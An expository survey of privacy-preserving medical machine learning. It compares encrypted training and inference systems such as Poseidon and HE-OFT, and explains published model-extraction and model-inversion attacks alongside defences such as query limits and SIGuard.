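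One X-ray took 0.43 seconds and 9.2 megabytes of traffic. The accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for a standard classifier built on the same public network without encryption. The images were only 128 by 128 pixels, which may be too coarse for small findings. In the system of Wei and colleagues, unlike the slower ones, the company can't adapt the public part of the network to its own X-rays without revealing what it has learned from them. This doesn't matter to a company that has only added a final layer to a free network, but one that has spent years training the whole network on its own images would have to use a slower system like that of Yu and colleagues.

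## Federated models that no hospital can read

In the chest X-ray systems, either the company that built the model or the three hospitals that trained it could read it. Competing hospitals may want to train a model together and charge for its predictions without any of them being able to take a copy. The model then has to stay encrypted from the first round of training onwards, under a key that no hospital holds. Multiparty homomorphic encryption provides such a key.

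### A key in three pieces

Suppose North, South and East choose the secret numbers 120, 340 and 57, and keep only the last three digits of every result. The decryption key is the sum, 517, but nobody adds it up. To create a public key, each hospital multiplies its secret by the same public number, adds a small random error and publishes the result. The sum of the three results is the public key, and the errors stop anyone from recovering the secrets by division. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* stresses that the full secret key never exists in one place.

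Anyone can encrypt with the public key and compute on the encrypted numbers. Each encrypted number is a pair. Decrypting it means multiplying the second part by the secret key, adding the first part, and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the lung patient's score of 26 is encrypted as the pair 407 and 7. With the whole key, 517, 407 + 7 × 517 = 4,026, which leaves 26. Without it, each hospital multiplies the 7 by its own secret, and the three get 840, 380 and 399. Adding these to 407 gives 2,026, which again leaves 26. If East refuses, the other two get 627 and learn nothing about the score, because East's part could be any number.

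In the real scheme, the numbers are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and each hospital adds noise to its part before sending it. Without the noise, anyone could divide 840 by 7 and learn North's secret. The scheme scales the message up first, so the noise affects only digits that nobody needs.

In this example, all three hospitals have to take part in decryption. A threshold version lets any group of a chosen number of hospitals decrypt, so the system keeps working when a hospital is offline, but a group of that size could also collude to read everything.

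If the hospitals sent their parts unencrypted, an eavesdropper could add them up and read the patient's score. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2024) explains how a key switch prevents this. Each hospital encrypts its part with the querier's public key before sending it. The parts then add up to a score that only the querier can decrypt, so the hospitals never see it.

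Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels, so long calculations also require the hospitals to refresh the encrypted number when no levels are left. Each hospital adds a large random mask to its part of the decryption, so that the sum of the parts shows only the number plus all the masks. The hospitals then subtract the masks under a fresh encryption. Each refresh requires a message from every hospital.

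### Poseidon trains a network under encryption

Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) used this scheme in *Poseidon* to train neural networks and answer queries on them, which they report nobody had done before. One hospital encrypts random starting weights and sends them to the others. Each hospital runs a batch of its own unencrypted records through the encrypted model to get an encrypted gradient. The hospitals add up their gradients, the first hospital updates the weights, and the next round begins. A hospital can't read any gradient, even its own, so it can't carry out gradient inversion. Poseidon approximates functions such as ReLU with polynomials.

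To get a prediction, the querier, who can be an outsider, encrypts the query under the common key. Any hospital can then run the query through the model, with the others helping to refresh the encrypted numbers. A key switch re-encrypts the result under the querier's key. Even if all the hospitals but one pool everything they have seen, they can't read the last hospital's records, the model or an outsider's query. This guarantee holds only if every party follows the protocol.

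| Data | Parties | Accuracy, one party alone | Accuracy, Poseidon | Accuracy, pooled and unencrypted | Training time | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 10 | 93.9% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 1.5 min | 0.21 s |
| Epileptic seizures | 10 | 89.9% | 90.4% | 93.6% | 14 min | 0.30 s |
| Credit card defaults | 10 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 8.6 min | 0.26 s |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 87.8% | 89.9% | 92.1% | 1.5 h | 0.38 s |
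| Small colour photographs | 50 | 26.8% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 175 h | 3.6 s |

The credit card network has two layers and was trained on 30,000 records. Sav and colleagues report its training time as 8.7 minutes in their text and 8.6 in their table. They extrapolated the times for the photographs from smaller measurements and simulated the accuracy without encryption.

Training together was clearly worthwhile for the breast tumour data, but it gained only half a percentage point for the seizure data. The same distributed training with the same polynomials but no encryption would have gained 1.2 points, so encryption removed more than half of the benefit. The researchers divided public data evenly and at random among simulated parties, whereas real hospitals differ in the patients they see. In a preliminary test, accuracy on the digits fell by 6% when one party held 90% of the data. The simulated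 network had a delay of only 0.17 milliseconds, and hospitals in different cities would wait longer for each exchange.

Secret sharing can be much faster. Training a larger network for the digits with three parties took Poseidon 73.1 hours and FALCON 0.56 hours. FALCON secret-shares the data among three servers and assumes that most of them are honest. Poseidon is about 130 times slower, but the records never leave the hospitals, even as shares, and each hospital has to trust only itself. Some consortia might accept slower training in exchange for that protection.

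Poseidon appeared five years before Lin and colleagues claimed that earlier systems left either the query or the model exposed. It hides both during the same prediction, and unlike PriMIA, it hides the model even from the hospitals that trained it.

Chen and colleagues adapted Poseidon's methods for patients whose own data are split between institutions, for example with blood values at one clinic and a scan at another. Each institution fills in zeros for the values it doesn't have and encrypts the list. A server adds the encrypted lists to get the complete encrypted query and runs an encrypted model on it. Chen and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a network of only 1,198 parameters.

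### HE-OFT encrypts only the last layer

Training a large network entirely under encryption takes too long. For one with six image-processing layers and 100 classes, the estimate for Poseidon is 1,404 hours, or more than eight weeks. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, published a way round this in October 2026. Their hospitals, which they call clients, do all the training on readable data and encrypt only the result:

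1. Every client downloads the same public network, called the backbone, which somebody has already trained on general text or images. The client leaves it unchanged and trains two small additions on its own records. One is an adapter, which adjusts the backbone to local data. The other is a final layer, which turns the backbone's 768 output numbers into a score for each class.
2. The client keeps the adapter. It works out how far the final layer has moved from a common starting point, multiplies the changes for each class by its number of cases in that class, and uploads the encrypted results with its encrypted case numbers. It does this only once.
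3. The server adds up the uploads and divides by the total number of cases in each class, all under encryption. This produces a shared final layer that nobody ever decrypts.
4. To ask about a new case, a client runs the data through the backbone on its own computer and encrypts the 768 numbers.
5. The server applies the encrypted final layer to them and finds the class with the highest score, still under encryption.
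6. A quorum of clients switches the winning label to the querier's key.

The weighting in step 2 gives clients with more cases of a disease more influence over how the model recognises it. Suppose North has 30 malignant nodules and its training raised one weight by 0.4, South has 10 and raised it by 0.8, and East has none. The server receives the products 12, 8 and 0 and the case counts 30, 10 and 0, all encrypted, and raises the shared weight by 20/40 = 0.5. The total of 40 has to stay encrypted, because North and South could together subtract their own cases from it to get East's.

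Kanpak and colleagues tested HE-OFT with ten clients on four text tasks and one image task, none of them clinical.

| Task | Classes | One client alone | HE-OFT | Merged model, decrypted | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 48% | 67% | 74% | 92% |
| Types of question | 6 | 40% | 61% | 71% | 97% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 14 | 45% | 79% | 93% | 99% |
| Banking enquiries | 77 | 25% | 69% | 76% | 92% |
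| Photographs | 100 | 20% | 76% | 78% | 89% |

HE-OFT reached 61 to 79% accuracy, while a client training alone reached 20 to 48%. The gain looks large partly because the researchers gave each client data mostly from a few classes, and a client can't learn to recognise a class it has never seen. This split resembles specialist clinics more than general hospitals, which would probably gain less from training together. On the encyclopaedia entries, HE-OFT's accuracy rose to 97% when the classes were spread more evenly.

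Encryption itself did not reduce accuracy. In a check on the news task, all 32 encrypted answers matched the unencrypted ones. On every task except the encyclopaedia entries, HE-OFT lost more accuracy from dividing the data and merging the results once than from keeping the model secret.

### Seven minutes for a label

On one processor core, a query took 7 minutes 23 seconds with four classes and 28 minutes 33 seconds with 100. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor would cut these times to 56 seconds and 4 minutes 15 seconds. They based the estimate on a single refresh, which took 2.28 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 instead of about 23, and have not run a whole query that way.

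Finding the highest score takes nearly all the time. Because the scores are encrypted, the server compares them in a knockout tournament, and each comparison needs many refreshes. Four classes take two rounds and 100 take seven. By the same pattern, a yes-or-no diagnosis would take one round and roughly half the time of four classes. Sending the querier all the scores would take only 2.6 seconds on one core, but the querier could then use them to reconstruct the final layer, as the next section explains. Poseidon is much faster partly because it returns the scores.

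With ten clients, a query causes only 13.5 MiB of traffic because the server refreshes the numbers by itself, using special keys that the clients create together beforehand. If the clients helped with each refresh instead, the tournament for four classes would take 31 seconds rather than 401, but traffic could reach 1.6 GiB for a query with 100 classes. Ten hospitals with fast connections might well prefer the quicker version. Setup takes another 344 MiB per client, plus 8.7 GiB for the refresh keys.

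A medical system divides the work in a similar way but protects less information. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), three clients encrypt 768-number summaries of tissue images, and a server classifies the summaries without decrypting them. Encryption added 0.73 seconds to a training pass of about 11 seconds. The server never sends the classifier to the clients, but it holds it unencrypted, so whoever runs the server can copy it.

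| | Poseidon | HE-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Each hospital sees only its own | Each client sees only its own |
| Query | Only the querier sees it | Only the querier sees it |
| Model | Nobody can read it | Nobody can read the shared final layer, the backbone is public, and each client has its own adapter |
| Answer | Only the querier sees the scores | Only the querier sees the label |
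| Time per query | 0.2–0.4 s for small networks | 7–29 min on one core, an estimated 1–4 min with a graphics processor |
| Who must behave | All parties follow the protocol, and at least one doesn't collude | The same, but if clients may cheat, the server must be honest |

### Why the server must be honest

If everyone follows the protocol, HE-OFT's server can collude with all but one of the clients and still learn nothing about the remaining client's data. But a server that breaks the protocol could expose the shared final layer, because the clients help decrypt whatever it sends them without being able to see what it is. The server could submit part of the layer in place of a patient's label, and the key switch would deliver it to a colluding querier. With four classes, the whole layer fits into one encrypted message, so a single request could reveal all of it.

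Even a careful client cannot detect when a server sends it encrypted model weights to decrypt in place of an encrypted label. Kanpak and colleagues prove that telling the two apart would require breaking the encryption. Their security proof for cheating clients therefore has to assume an honest server, as would a proof for any other design in which clients decrypt what a server sends them.

A client could instead check the server by repeating its calculation, which always gives the same output for the same encrypted inputs, but this would double the computation for each query. The server could also attach a cryptographic proof that it had done the right calculation. HE-OFT includes neither check.

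Another weakness of the tested version is that it adds much less noise to the clients' parts of the decryption than the proof requires. A querier working with the server could submit the same query about 500,000 times, average out the noise and recover the common key. The encrypted label is the same every time, so the server could store it and repeat only the key switch, which takes less than a second. Repeating the full seven-minute computation for every query would take a single core seven years. Kanpak and colleagues recommend blocking duplicate queries and adding far more noise, which would not slow the answers.

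### Inspecting a model through noise

If nobody can read a model, nobody can check it in the usual ways. Researchers normally track a model's errors during training to decide when to stop, and look for signs that one site's data are making the model worse. Sav and colleagues fix the number of training rounds in advance. They suggest that hospitals could set aside some patients' data, measure the encrypted model's error on them and decrypt only the average. This would show when to stop training, but not which hospital had mislabelled its scans. In HE-OFT, a client can upload a deliberately distorted final layer, and the server can't detect the distortion.

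Even choosing between two finished versions of a model is difficult. HE-OFT can apply the shared final layer to the plain backbone or to each client's adapted one. Which works better depends on the task. When clients tested both on their own held-out data and voted, they chose correctly in only 8 of 27 trials, because each client's adapter looks best on the kind of data it was trained on. A fairer estimate, which the clients and server can compute under encryption, chose correctly in 23 of the 27. The encrypted test took almost seven minutes with five clients and four classes, and almost two hours with 20 clients and 100 classes.

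Hospitals can still test an encrypted model by running it on the records of patients whose outcomes they know. A thousand records would take about five minutes at Poseidon's speed, but at least five days with HE-OFT on one core. Such a test can show that a model does badly on, say, older women, but the hospitals couldn't read the model to find out why.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a compromise. When the participants want to inspect the model, the server adds random noise to an encrypted copy, which they then decrypt together. Training continues on the original, so the noise doesn't build up from round to round. At the end, the participants decrypt a noisy copy of the final model and release it. Anyone can then use it without limit, whereas adding noise to each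 prediction would use up some of the privacy budget with every query.

The experiment tested this method on handwriting from 188 people, with 100 taking part in each training run. It compared the method with ordinary federated learning in which participants add noise to their updates in every round.

| Method | Estimated epsilon after 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| Noise in every update, no encryption | 9.13 |
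| Encrypted training, noisy copy inspected every round | 8.43 |
| Encrypted training, noisy copy released only at the end | 6.02 |

Encrypted training also gave a more accurate model, and the advantage was larger in a second test with more noise. But inspection weakens privacy. An epsilon of 8.43 allows one person's data to make a result about 4,600 times more likely, compared with about 410 times at 6.02. Both epsilons are estimates from an attack on thousands of trained models, not guarantees, and a better attack could raise them. Yıldırım and colleagues only simulated the encryption, because training so many models under it would have taken too long.

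The experiment measured what inspection leaks, but nobody has yet shown that inspecting the noisy copies would reveal a hospital with bad data. Yıldırım and colleagues leave detecting such anomalies to later work. The server also has to keep the noise secret, because a participant who knew the noise could subtract it and get the exact model.

A more basic objection for hospitals that want to sell predictions is that a noisy copy good enough to inspect is probably good enough to use, and every participant gets one. The proposal protects the people in the training data but gives up the model secrecy that Poseidon and HE-OFT were designed to keep. A consortium could instead decrypt only a few test results, but it would then know less about its own model.

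### What hospitals have computed this way

Research on real patient data has used multiparty homomorphic encryption to produce statistics. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2026) describes a system from the Cancer Registry of Norway and the Norwegian Computing Center. For each point in time, each site counts the patients still under observation and the deaths or other events, then encrypts the counts. A coordinator adds up the encrypted counts, and a committee of key holders decrypts the totals, from which anyone can draw the survival curve. *Secure bioinformatics* also performed statistical analysis, using clinical, genetic and heart imaging data from the National Heart Centre Singapore. An earlier study with researchers from Lausanne University Hospital, *Truly privacy-preserving federated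 analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021), applied the method to precision medicine.

These projects show that hospitals and registries can work with a divided key, but their goal was not to keep a prediction model encrypted. The Norwegian system decrypts its totals because people are meant to read them. This also makes it easier to run, since the key holders are needed only when a new analysis is ready, whereas a hidden model requires them for every patient. In Poseidon, and in HE-OFT as tested, if one hospital's server is down, none of the others can get predictions. Requiring only some of the hospitals to take part would avoid this, but it would also let a smaller group collude to read the model.

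## What the answers reveal when everything else is encrypted

Secure inference should let the querier learn only the prediction, according to *MUSE* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021). This guarantee applies to each prediction separately, but a querier who keeps the answers can combine them to work out the model.

### Three queries for two weights

The lung specialist's rule can also include a constant, as most real scores do. The score is then b + w₁ × age + w₂ × smoking, with age and smoking both in decades. A querier who doesn't know b, w₁ or w₂ asks about three patients.

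| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| Aged 60, smoked for 40 years | 31 |
| Aged 70, smoked for 40 years | 34 |
| Aged 60, smoked for 50 years | 33 |

Ten more years of age add 3 points and ten more years of smoking add 2, so w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 2. The constant is 31 − 3 × 6 − 2 × 4 = 5. All three patients are plausible, so a filter for implausible values would not have rejected them.

A score with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each exact answer gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them all. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic works on logistic regression. The querier converts the returned probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is again a weighted sum.

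Tramèr and colleagues trained their own models on commercial prediction services and then copied them by sending queries. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon's service took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At the lowest price Google then allowed for predictions, that many queries would have cost 74 cents.

Rounding the answers gives the model only limited protection. Suppose the lung model returns probabilities, and its weighted sum is −7 + 0.6 × age + 0.5 × smoking. For the same three patients, the exact answers are 19.8%, 31.0% and 28.9%. If the platform rounds them to 20%, 31% and 29%, the querier calculates weights of 0.59 and 0.49 and a constant of −6.87. Asking about a 90-year-old instead of the 70-year-old improves the estimate of the age weight to 0.597, because the rounding error is spread over three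 decades of age instead of one.

Returning only labels, without scores, slows the querier down more. Suppose the platform returns just "high risk" or "low risk", with the cutoff at 50%. The querier can hold years of smoking at 40 and vary the age until the label changes, at about 83. A search that halves the range each time finds the right year in seven queries, since 2⁷ is 128. A second search, with years of smoking at 50, finds the change at about 75. These two points fix the line between high and low risk, so 14 queries give a close copy of the labels, though not of the percentages. For neural networks and models with several categories, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without scores as with them. Their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

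A querier can copy a decision tree, even though it has no weights to solve for, because many services return a confidence value with each label. Patients who reach the same branch get the same value, so a querier who changes one trait at a time can see where the value changes and therefore where the tree splits. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees this way with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

### Copying a cancer detector from its labels

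Solving equations is impractical for an image network with millions of weights, so an attacker trains a substitute on the original's answers. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tried this on a network that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They limited themselves to 5,000 queries and saw only the most likely category for each.

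The researchers had none of the original model's training images, so they took 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos. They submitted 5,000 of these frames to the original model and trained a first model on its answers. This first model then predicted labels for the remaining frames, with help from a slowly updated version of the network being trained. They trained the final copy of the original on both its answers and the confident predictions.

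The best copy was 77% accurate, compared with 90% for the original. It caught 90% of the cancers, close to the original's 93%, but correctly cleared only 76% of the other patients, against the original's 90%. Raj and colleagues stress that the copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70% and 68%. But both radiologists raised fewer false alarms than the copy, which matters when the next step may be surgery.

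A second experiment, on a network that recognises COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, went worse for the attacker. The copies were 64 to 66% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, and one of them recognised only a third of the COVID-19 cases. So 5,000 queries may not be enough to copy a network, but a company still can't assume that its own is safe.

Slow encryption has unintentionally helped defend against attacks that need thousands of queries. Running 5,000 queries would take a pair of machines 52 days at the 15 minutes per image in the CrypTFlow2 study, but only four hours at the 2.9 seconds that Yu and colleagues reported for a smaller network.

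### Guessing a gene from a dose

Answers can expose patients as well as models. In model inversion, an attacker who knows a person's outcome uses the model to infer one of that person's hidden traits. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied this attack for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke and too much causes bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers have therefore fitted linear models that predict the dose from these genes and details such as age, height, weight and race.

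The attacker knows a patient's dose and background and wants the patient's VKORC1 genotype. There are three possible genotypes, so the attacker runs the model on the patient's background once with each and compares the predicted doses with the real one. In this invented example, the patient takes 3.2 mg a day, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 mg.

| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 3.2 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
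|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.36 | 6.0 mg | 0.175 | 0.063 | 11% |
| A/G | 0.34 | 4.5 mg | 0.687 | 0.234 | 39% |
| A/A | 0.30 | 3.0 mg | 0.991 | 0.297 | 50% |

The fit is the height of the bell curve at the patient's real dose, relative to its peak. The attacker would guess A/A, although G/G is the most common. If other traits are missing too, the attacker considers every possible combination of them and picks the genotype with the largest sum

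Σ π(y, f(x)) · Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ).

The sum covers every possible patient x who has that genotype and matches the known facts. Here f(x) is the predicted dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability that the real dose is y when the model predicts f(x), and pᵢ(xᵢ) is how common each trait is.

Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the model to 2,644 patients from an international dataset. The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype correctly in up to 58% of them, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing.

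It is debatable whether this is a leak from the training records. The attack was only about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so it mostly reveals a biological link between a gene and a dose. People who never took part in the study are almost as exposed as those who did. A critic could fairly call that link medical knowledge and count only the 3-point difference as a breach.

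Encrypting the queries wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. If the attacker knows everything except the patient's genotypes for the two genes, 18 queries cover all the combinations (three for VKORC1 times six for CYP2C9).

### Noise and simulated strokes

Fredrikson and colleagues then fitted warfarin models with differential privacy, which they acknowledge doesn't explicitly aim to hide traits. It still protected against the attack when the noise was strong. In linear models with an epsilon of 1 or less, the attack inferred VKORC1 no better for training patients than for others, and it beat simple guessing by only about 5 points.

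To find out what the noise would do to patients, they simulated a clinical trial using 853 people whose records had not been used to fit the models. One group started on a fixed dose of 10 mg a day, another on the dose from the ordinary model, and a third on the dose from a noisy model. A physiological simulation estimated how each patient's blood would clot over 90 days, with the dose adjusted at clinic visits according to standard rules.

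With an epsilon of 5 or less, the noisy models led to more strokes, more deaths and, in most cases, more bleeding than the fixed dose. The risk of such harm rose by as much as 26%. A fixed dose uses no genetic data, so at these settings it was safer and more private than the personalised one. At an epsilon of 20 or more, the noisy models could reduce some risks but barely protected the genetic data. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Fredrikson describes the ideal as no increase in harm and a large drop in the attacker's success, a combination that none of the tested settings achieved.

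The result applies to two ways of adding noise, and a larger dataset would have needed less noise. Randomised trials had not yet shown that genetic information improves warfarin dosing, so the benefit lost to the noise was also uncertain.

### Queriers who break the protocol

A malicious client can learn more than the answers. In the two-party chest X-ray protocols, the client is the hospital, and the protocols rely on it to pass on its shares of the intermediate results unchanged. A hospital that alters them can make an inner layer process numbers that no X-ray would produce. The final answers then reveal something about that layer, not just about the network as a whole. Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a malicious client can extract the entire model this way, as Chandran, Gupta and colleagues report in *SIMC*.

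*MUSE* fixes this by making the protocol fail if the querier tampers with its shares. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that it is 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols with the same protection and uses at most half their traffic, in some cases less than a third. They don't show how much slower it is than a protocol without that protection. The later *SIMC* is meant to give the same protection about as efficiently as a protocol for honest-but-curious parties. Neither is ready for a hospital to install based on a paper alone. The code that Lehmkuhl and colleagues published for running complete predictions is in a separate version with known bugs.

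Even a perfect repair wouldn't stop the 5,000 gallbladder queries, because Raj and colleagues broke no protocol.

### A limit of 100 queries in spinal surgery

If answers reveal more as they accumulate, the obvious defence is to limit how many each querier gets. Balaban, Magara and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning (PPML) Inference for Clinically Actionable Models*, tried to work out a safe number for a model that predicts mechanical complications after surgery for spinal deformity. Their data came from 244 patients at six European sites. They kept the models simple, with five or six small decision trees, so that surgeons could understand them.

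The server runs the trees under homomorphic encryption and replaces each comparison with a multiplication. Suppose the cut points for age are 40, 50, 60 and 70, which make five age groups. The querier encodes a 65-year-old as 0 0 0 1 0 and encrypts that row. The test "younger than 70?" is the row 1 1 1 1 0. Multiplying the two rows place by place and adding the results gives 1, which means yes. The test "younger than 60?" is 1 1 1 0 0, which gives 0, meaning no. Queriers need the cut points to encode a patient, so the model owner hides the real ones among random extras, 16 per feature.

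A query took 7.6 seconds. The server's calculation took about 0.4 seconds, and preparing and encrypting the query took most of the rest. The encrypted predictions matched the unencrypted ones for every patient tested. Before replying, the server multiplies the score by a random positive number, so the querier can see whether the score is above or below zero but not by how much.

To test the limit, Balaban and colleagues set aside one or two sites as attackers and trained the original model on the others. The attackers submitted their own patients' data, sometimes adding invented patients, and trained copies of the model on its answers. Accuracy here means how often a copy correctly predicted what happened to patients in a separate test group.

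| Attackers | Queries | Average accuracy of the copies | Share of the original's features that the copies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site (original: 76%) | 53 | 49% | 21% |
| | 103 | 31% | 62% |
| | 203 | 36% | 89% |
| | 653 | 37% | 81% |
| Two sites (original: 77%) | 66 | 73% | 25% |
| | 116 | 63% | 41% |
| | 216 | 61% | 79% |
| | 666 | 55% | 76% |

Invented patients made the copies less accurate but helped the attackers find out which features the model uses. The largest jumps came within about the first 200 queries, and Balaban and colleagues recommend a limit of 100 per user. The busiest site had 70 suitable patients in ten years, so at that rate 100 queries would last it about 14 years.

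The table is less reassuring than the recommendation. Two sites working together needed only 66 queries, well under the limit, to make copies that were 4 points less accurate than the original, a difference of about one patient in a test group of roughly 30. How much the queries contributed is unclear, because two hospitals with 66 patients could have trained a model on their own outcomes. Comparing the copies with such a model would show whether the queries added anything of value.

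A limit per user is also weak against the collusion that the experiment simulated, since two sites can pool 200 queries. The limit works only because the server withholds the score. If it returned exact scores, eight queries would be enough to recover a linear model with seven features. Balaban and colleagues conclude that a model simple enough for surgeons to understand can't realistically be kept secret without restricting its output.

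### What each defence costs the doctor

Anything the model owner withholds from a thief, honest doctors lose as well.

| Defence | What it hinders | What still works | Cost to an honest doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query limit | Copying that needs many answers | Collusion, or copying a very simple model | Fewer patients and fewer repeat questions |
| Labels only | Solving for the weights directly | Slower copying | No way to tell a borderline case from a clear one |
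| Noise in the answers | Some copying methods | Other copying methods | Less accurate predictions |
| *SIGuard* | Most membership inference | Copying from labels | Altered percentages and a longer wait |

The figure of 14 years assumes one query per patient. The spinal model takes account of how many vertebrae will be joined, so a surgeon might query it several times to compare plans. At five queries per patient, 100 queries would last less than three years. A busy emergency department could use that many in a day or two.

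Returning only a label, as HE-OFT does, takes away information that doctors use. Only 36% of the patients flagged by an earlier version of the spinal model later had a complication. A surgeon who sees "high risk" would want to know whether the patient is just over the threshold or far above it.

Raj and colleagues tested three defences that alter the answers, each against three ways of copying the gallbladder model. One defence lowered the owner's accuracy from 89% to 80%, yet two of the three copies became more accurate. Another, Adaptive Misinformation, gives misleading answers to queries that look unlike the training data. It lowered the owner's accuracy by less than a point and made two copies 9 and 13 points less accurate, though the third improved. Its approach is harder to accept in medicine than for holiday photographs, because a real patient with an unusual gallbladder can look as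 unlike the training data as an image sent to copy the model, and that patient most needs a correct answer.

*SIGuard* adds noise more selectively. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed it to counter membership inference, which they found works about as well on encrypted predictions as on ordinary ones. Three servers hold the model's scores as secret shares. Before releasing them, the servers search for a small change that makes a simulated attack inconclusive about whether the patient was in the training data, while keeping the most likely label the same. The search runs for a fixed number of steps because the number needed can reveal whether the patient was in that data. In one dataset, no training record needed more than 160 steps, so a longer search would reveal to a server that the patient's record was not among them.

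On Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays, *SIGuard* reduced one attack's accuracy from 78% to 54%, where 50% is chance. A stronger attack was still about 73% accurate. *SIGuard* added about a second of waiting on a local network but almost two minutes on a slower connection between sites. The label stays correct, but a doctor can no longer treat the percentage as the model's real estimate. *SIGuard* also would not have slowed the gallbladder attack, which used only labels.

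### Abuse that the server cannot see

A company that can read its queries has some chance of noticing someone trying to steal its model. It might see the same patient return with a different age each time, hundreds of cases close to either side of the decision boundary, or ultrasound frames from a public video. When queries are encrypted, it sees only an account name, a time and a block of random-looking numbers. Modern schemes add fresh randomness to every encryption, so even two identical queries look different.

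The server can't check that a query describes a possible patient either. In the spinal system, a querier could mark two age groups at once, although no real patient belongs to two. Balaban and colleagues assume that queriers follow the protocol. Extra cryptographic checks could reject such queries, but they would accept the queries for the three ordinary lung patients whose scores revealed the whole rule.

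Attackers who run short of queries have other routes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists side channels, which are accidental leaks from the machine that runs the model. Balaban and colleagues guard against one such leak by adding dummy trees so that the response time doesn't reveal the model's size.

A company can still see who is asking and how often. It can verify that each account belongs to a real hospital, set a single query limit for hospitals that might collude, and use the contract to forbid copying the model. To prove a breach, it would probably need the hospital to keep a readable log of its queries and open it to an auditor, who would then see the patients' data.

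## A platform that blurs the query and swaps the doctors' answers

Encryption suits a fitted model, but a doctor who relies on judgement has to read the patient's values. For platforms such as WeDoctor and MORE Health, where several doctors advise one patient, Lin and colleagues propose altering the data instead. Their system rounds traits such as age and weight before the doctors see them, and swaps the doctors' numerical answers before they reach the platform. In their tests, this barely reduced accuracy. But they tested it against attackers who treat the altered data as accurate, and someone who knows how the system works can undo much of the protection with simple arithmetic.

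### From one patient's age to a joint answer

The system leaves out the patient's name and other direct identifiers. It blurs traits such as age, weight and race, which may also appear next to a name in a public table. It sends confidential values, such as a test result, to the doctors unchanged.

To blur a trait, the system halves its permitted range k times, which gives 2^k equal intervals, and replaces the patient's value with the midpoint of its interval. Suppose the platform accepts ages from 20 to 100 and the patient chooses k = 4. Each of the 16 intervals covers five years, so a 63-year-old's query gives the age as 62.5. In general, a value in interval number j, counting from 0, becomes

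a + (b − a) · (2j + 1) / 2^(k+1),

where a and b are the ends of the range. A smaller k makes the query vaguer.

The doctors' side has four steps:

1. The platform estimates how many past patients each doctor's judgement rests on, using details such as job title, education and years of work. It tells each doctor their own number and the total.
2. Each doctor makes a prediction from the blurred query and multiplies it by their share of the total.
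3. A closed program ranks these contributions and swaps them in pairs. A lower and an upper bound set how many ranks apart the two members of a pair can be.
4. The platform receives the swapped contributions, discards any that are almost zero, and adds up the rest.

Suppose six doctors with equal numbers of past patients estimate the chance that a nodule is malignant, and the bounds are 2 and 3.

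| Doctor | Prediction | Contribution | What the platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 8 |
| B | 54% | 9 | 6 |
| C | 48% | 8 | 10 |
| D | 42% | 7 | 5 |
| E | 36% | 6 | 9 |
| F | 30% | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 45 | 45 |

The program swapped A's answer with C's, B's with E's and D's with F's. The patient still gets the correct average, 45%, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. But a platform that stores the answer it received under A's name will get C's 48% instead of A's 60%.

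The swapping method comes from *Protecting Privacy Against Record Linkage Disclosure* (2011) by Li and Sarkar, who designed it to mask a whole dataset. Lin and colleagues add threshold decryption to keep the platform from seeing the swaps. Threshold decryption works only if enough key holders take part, and in this system every doctor must take part.

| | Who sees it if the system works as intended |
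|---|---|
| Training records | Each doctor sees only their own |
| Query | The doctors see blurred traits and exact confidential values |
| Model | Each doctor keeps their own, and the platform sees swapped answers |
| Answer | The patient and the platform |
| Time per query | Blurring is immediate, but no time for the swap or the full answer is published |

### What the two risk measures count

In the attribute attack, the attacker accepts the nearest row of a public table if it lies within a distance μ of the query. Suppose the table gives the patient's traits to within μ of their true values. If blurring has moved the query by more than 2μ, the patient's row is more than μ away from it, and the attacker rejects the match. The patient-side measure, which Lin and colleagues call correct orientation (CO), is the share of patients whose traits moved too little for this:

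CO = share of patients with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2μ,

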